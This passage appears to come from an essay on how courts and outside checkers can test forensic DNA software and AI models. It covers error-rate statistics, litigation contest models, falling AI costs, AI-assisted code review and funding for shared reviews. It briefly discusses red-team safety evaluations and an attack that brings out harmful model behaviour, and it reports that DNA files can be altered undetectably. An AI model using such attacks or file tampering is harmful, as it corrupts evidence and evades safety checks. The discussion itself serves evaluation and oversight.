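The rule assumes that the checker knows the right answer to every test, so it works for false inclusions but not for the size of a likelihood ratio. It also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the cases the program will meet in use. Independence is easy to overestimate. A laboratory that compares 40 mixtures with 700 non-contributors each, as the researchers who tested FST did, makes 28,000 comparisons. If all were independent and none went wrong, the upper limit would be about 0.01%. But if an unusual mixture can spoil every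 comparison made with it, the laboratory has effectively run only 40 tests, and the limit is about 7%.

Disproving an exaggerated claim takes far fewer tests than proving a true one. Suppose a developer claims an error rate of 1 in 20,000 when the real rate is 1 in 100. A checker who runs 299 tests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If the developer's figure were right, that chance would be only about 1.5%. A few hundred known samples could therefore be very useful to a defendant, even though they could not confirm the developer's figure.

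The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of AI models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful answers on a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. This result is about 14 times as probable if the model's harm rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only about 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it provides very little evidence about rarer harms.

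One well-chosen test can replace many ordinary ones. In Kaur's example, an attack brings out harmful behaviour 90% of the time in a dangerous model and 10% of the time in a safe one. If the attack fails once, that is as strong evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary requests, assuming such requests cause harm 0.1% of the time in the dangerous model and 0.05% in the safe one. The percentages are invented, and a checker would need to know that the attack separates the two kinds of model. But the example gives a good reason to let checkers see source code, weights or fault logs, which can help them choose such tests.

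### A contest between unequal sides

Economists often model a lawsuit as a contest in which each side's chance of winning depends on the strength of its case and its effort. Suppose the checker's chance is mx/(mx + y), where x is the checker's effort, y is the deployer's, and m is the strength of the checker's case. If both make the same effort, a checker with m = 4 wins 80% of the time.

Let winning be worth V to each side, and let a unit of effort cost the checker c and the deployer d. Each side keeps adding effort until the last unit costs as much as it is worth:

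1. For the checker, this happens when Vmy/(mx + y)² = c.
2. For the deployer, it happens when Vmx/(mx + y)² = d.
3. Dividing the first equation by the second gives y/x = c/d, so cx = dy. The two sides spend the same amount of money.
4. Putting this back into the formula, the checker's chance of winning is m/(m + c/d).

If effort costs the checker four times as much, the chance is m/(m + 4), which is only 50% for a case with m = 4.

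| Checker's cost per unit of effort, relative to the deployer's | Chance of winning if m = 1 | Chance of winning if m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 50% | 80% |
| 2 times | 33% | 67% |
| 4 times | 20% | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% | 29% |

*Rent Seeking and Bias in Appeals Systems* (Friehe and Wohlschlegel, 2018) likewise finds that two sides with equal stakes spend equal amounts, however strong or weak the case is. A court that compared only their bills would therefore see no inequality, even if the checker got a quarter as much work for the money. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) treats an outcome as just when the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's actual fault. If m reflects the true merits, this formula meets a similar standard only when effort costs both sides the same.

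If AI makes effort ten times cheaper for everyone, the ratio c/d does not change, and neither do the odds. Each side buys ten times as much effort for the same money. Katz shows in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* that in a more general model an equal change in costs can shift the odds, but only if one side's returns to extra effort diminish faster than the other's. Cheaper effort would improve the deployer's odds, for example, if its lawyers still had useful work to do after the checker had run out of tests. It could also improve the checker's odds if the deployer ran out of useful work first.

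When checking has fixed costs, a fall in all prices can raise the checker's chance of winning. After paying for its effort, the checker can expect to gain V × p², where p is now its chance of winning. With V at $100,000 and an even chance, that is $25,000. If the checker must first run 60,000 tests at a dollar each, the contest is not worth entering and the deployer wins by default. If all prices fall tenfold, the tests cost $6,000, the checker enters, and its chance of winning rises from zero to 50%. Katz notes that fixed costs can keep grievances out of court when they are small or unlikely to succeed.

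The model assumes both sides can spend as much as is worthwhile, which a poor defendant often cannot do. In the example, each side would spend $25,000. If the checker has only $5,000 and the deployer knows it, the deployer's best response is to spend about $17,400, and the checker's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 22%. Making effort cheaper for both sides leaves it at 22%.

Giving the checker a working copy of the program would help, because it lowers c without lowering d. Halving c raises the checker's chance for m = 4 from 50% to 67%. A rule on the burden of proof raises m instead. Courts can also make extra effort count for less, for instance by limiting the length of submissions. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) describes contests in which each side's effort is raised to a power. With an exponent of one half, four times the effort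 has only twice the effect, and the checker's chance again rises from 50% to 67%. But useful effort then counts for less too.

Unequal stakes have the same effect as unequal costs. A developer who expects other courts to follow a ruling has more to gain from it than the case itself is worth, and Katz concludes that such repeat players have a systematic advantage. A defendant facing prison may care far more about the result than the developer, but in the model this increases the defendant's effort only if the defendant has money to spend.

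### When one fact is enough

The contest model treats persuasion as a matter of quantity. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies parties who try to influence a decision maker with information the decision maker can verify. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises one of its results: if there is always some party who wants the truth known, whatever it is, all of it comes out. The other side's budget then does not matter. A record proving that Horizon had created a false shortfall in Seema Misra's accounts would have helped her however much the Post Office spent on lawyers.

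A sceptical judge may not need an opposing party to find out what a developer knows. Suppose a developer knows, and can prove, that its program's error rate is 1%, 2% or 3%. The judge considers all three equally likely, so if the developer stays silent, the judge assumes the average, 2%. A developer with a rate of 1% will therefore disclose it. The judge then takes silence to mean 2% or 3%, an average of 2.5%, so a developer with a rate of 2% will disclose it too. After that, the judge can infer from silence that the rate is 3%. The EU's presumption against manufacturers who withhold evidence relies on much the same reasoning.

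This works only if the judge knows that the developer has measured the rate and understands what it means. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between the parties may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, but is not generally enough when the decision maker is neither. The judge can need to know less when the parties' interests are strongly opposed, as they usually are in a trial. But the party who wants a fact known must also have the proof. Misra wanted the court to know about Horizon's faults, but the people who had the records did not want it to know.

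In Gentzkow and Kamenica's counterexample, competition between two drug companies suppresses information. Each company can reveal whether its own drug works for a given patient, but nothing about its rival's. If both stay silent, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one reveals its results, it sells to 20% and its silent rival to 40%, so neither reveals anything, although each would sell to 34% if both did. If each company could also test its rival's drug, each would want to publish the results, and patients could learn everything. Opposing interests are therefore most useful when each side can examine the other's product, as defendants have asked to do in the disputes over source code.

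Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that producing information costs nothing and that nobody can hide it among useless messages. Neither assumption holds in a dispute over software. Cheaper AI lowers the cost of testing, but it also helps a deployer answer a request for one test record with thousands of pages. A court that wants the benefits Milgrom and Roberts describe should therefore ask for specific documents in a form the checker can search.

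### Which prices are falling?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark was falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. Either rate would soon make many fixed costs affordable.

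But Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the most advanced models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned more before answering. The total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. So falling prices help a defence expert who needs a model good enough to read code, but may not help an outside evaluator who has to test the newest model.

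*EarlyEval* (2026) gives prices for testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Running a frontier model once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars. Running the most expensive model through a version of the benchmark with images costs more than $2,200. Each figure covers one run of one setup, but an evaluator usually needs many runs, for instance to find out whether different instructions or tools bring out more of a model's ability. A university could afford a few runs but might struggle to repeat them for every new model.

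A checker can avoid some of these charges by running a model on their own computer. In a review of its work from 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models a consumer graphics card can run were at most a year behind the frontier. Local models are especially useful for reviewing secret code. The judge's order in *Pickett* required an offline computer, so an expert could not have sent TrueAllele's code to a company's AI service. A court could allow a local model on the same machine without much extra risk of a leak.

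Large AI developers can still outspend any checker on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Most of this presumably went to training models and serving customers, and the amount the company would spend on a dispute is unknown. But given spending on this scale, an evaluator is unlikely to win a dispute that depends on who can run more tests.

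### What AI-assisted review can find

HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack the reviews had missed, which halves HAWK's effective key strength. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage charges.

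That is far more than most defendants could pay, but it is small for a program that affects thousands of cases. If the price of such a review fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $7,700 after one year and about $600 after two. These figures are only a rough guide, because nobody has shown that the price of finding unknown flaws falls as fast as the price of answering benchmark questions. The $100,000 also paid for work that succeeded. Anthropic reports that work on several other cryptographic methods produced fairly limited improvements, so a checker who pays for a review may get much less for the money.

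Checking a result can take longer than finding it. Claude took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

This difference matters for forensic software. If an AI system reports that a DNA program crashes or drops a locus on a particular input, an expert can check by running the program. Checking a report that the program's model of drop-out is wrong for badly decayed DNA requires somebody to judge the argument and probably do laboratory work. AI is therefore likely to narrow the gap more for coding errors than for disputes about the model, although the largest known disagreements between DNA programs have come from models and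 settings.

AI could save a lot of labour. Perlin's estimate in *Pickett* of the time needed to read TrueAllele's code comes to 17,000 hours, which would cost about £1.4 million at the £83 an hour that English legal aid pays for some digital analysis. If an AI system instead flagged 1,000 suspicious places in the code, and an expert needed an hour to test each one, the testing would cost £83,000. The figures for the AI system are invented, and the result would depend on how many real faults it missed and how many false alarms it raised. Almost all of the remaining cost would be the expert's time, which AI has not made 13 times cheaper.

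Forensic experts have begun to use these tools. In August 2026, researchers, including some at the University of New Haven, disclosed that people can alter electronic DNA files without detection, though they had no proof that anyone had altered a particular file. Nathan Adams, the reviewer of FST and STRmix, wrote his first working edit with Claude in about 45 minutes, according to The Next Web. The edit combined two people's profiles in one file and raised no warning in software that many laboratories use. This shows how quickly an expert can demonstrate a suspected flaw. It is weaker evidence of what a defence lawyer could do alone, because Adams already knew the field and where to look.

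Developers can use the same tools to find and fix faults before anyone challenges the program. In the contest model, this would leave the checker no better off, but defendants would still benefit from a more accurate program. Their odds of winning a dispute therefore don't fully measure how cheaper AI affects them.

### Sharing the cost

Sharing a fixed cost makes it much easier to bear. A $60,000 set of tests comes to $600 each when 100 defendants split it, and an expert who has already studied a program needs less time for the next case. Because 84 American laboratories use STRmix, a single good review could serve many defendants, but only if its results can be used in other cases, which the protective order in *Pickett* would have prevented.

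| Arrangement | What it provides | What it does not provide | Who could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared defence laboratory | Known samples, staff and experience from earlier cases | Access to secret code | Whoever funds it |
| Court-appointed expert | One opinion for both sides, at public expense | Somebody to advise the defence | The judge, and any developer the expert has worked with |
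| Public computing power | Machine time for large tests | Expertise, data or code | The agency that chooses the users |
| Developer-funded evaluation | Money, and often access | A secure income if the findings are unwelcome | The developer |

A shared defence laboratory would address the widest range of shortages. It could make DNA mixtures from known contributors, keep old versions of programs where licences allow, and record which settings had caused problems. It would be independent of developers and prosecutors but not of its funders. A government that pays for both prosecutions and the laboratory can cut the laboratory's budget after an embarrassing case, so multi-year funding would be safer than an annual grant. The staff might also come to expect faults in every program. That bias is less dangerous than it would be in a neutral expert, because the prosecution has its own experts who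 can respond.

Universities can do some of this work. The University of New Haven's forensic DNA laboratory relies on donors, according to the university's *Research in Forensic Science* page. *The DNAForge Vulnerability* (2026) states that the researchers behind the August disclosure have no affiliation with the vendor whose files they examined and no financial interests to declare. This removes one obvious conflict. But donors can lose interest, and a university laboratory has no duty to take a particular defendant's case.

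Appointing a single court expert saves paying two people to run the same tests, and neither party chooses the expert for their opinions. But in a small field, a judge may struggle to find someone who has not worked with the developer or a rival, and nobody may notice what a single expert misses. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), as summarised by Gentzkow and Kamenica, studied experts who must work to gather information and whose pay depends only on the final decision. They found that employing two advocates with opposing interests either produces more information or costs less than employing one unbiased investigator. Expert witnesses normally cannot take a fee that depends on the verdict, so the result applies better to lawyers than to experts. It is still a reason to let each side question the court's expert and propose tests, instead of relying on the expert's neutrality alone.

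Checkers who use public computing power are free to reach any conclusion, provided the agency chooses users by the quality of their plans and not by the results it hopes for. Public computing power would be most useful for testing AI models and rerunning difficult DNA samples. A checker could also simulate 60,000 DNA mixtures and run the program on them. This would test the code well but would be a poor test of the program's model of DNA, because the simulated data would come from a model too.

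Developers have the most money and can grant access immediately, so having them pay for evaluation is often the quickest option. It also puts the cost on the party that profits from the system. But an evaluator who needs the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's view that its evaluators should not depend on it financially is sensible, but then someone else has to pay them. Developers could be required to pay into a common fund, with a regulator choosing the evaluators and setting their fees. The fund need not be large, since one ten-thousandth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $1 million, enough for ten reviews at the price of the one that found the weakness in HAWK.
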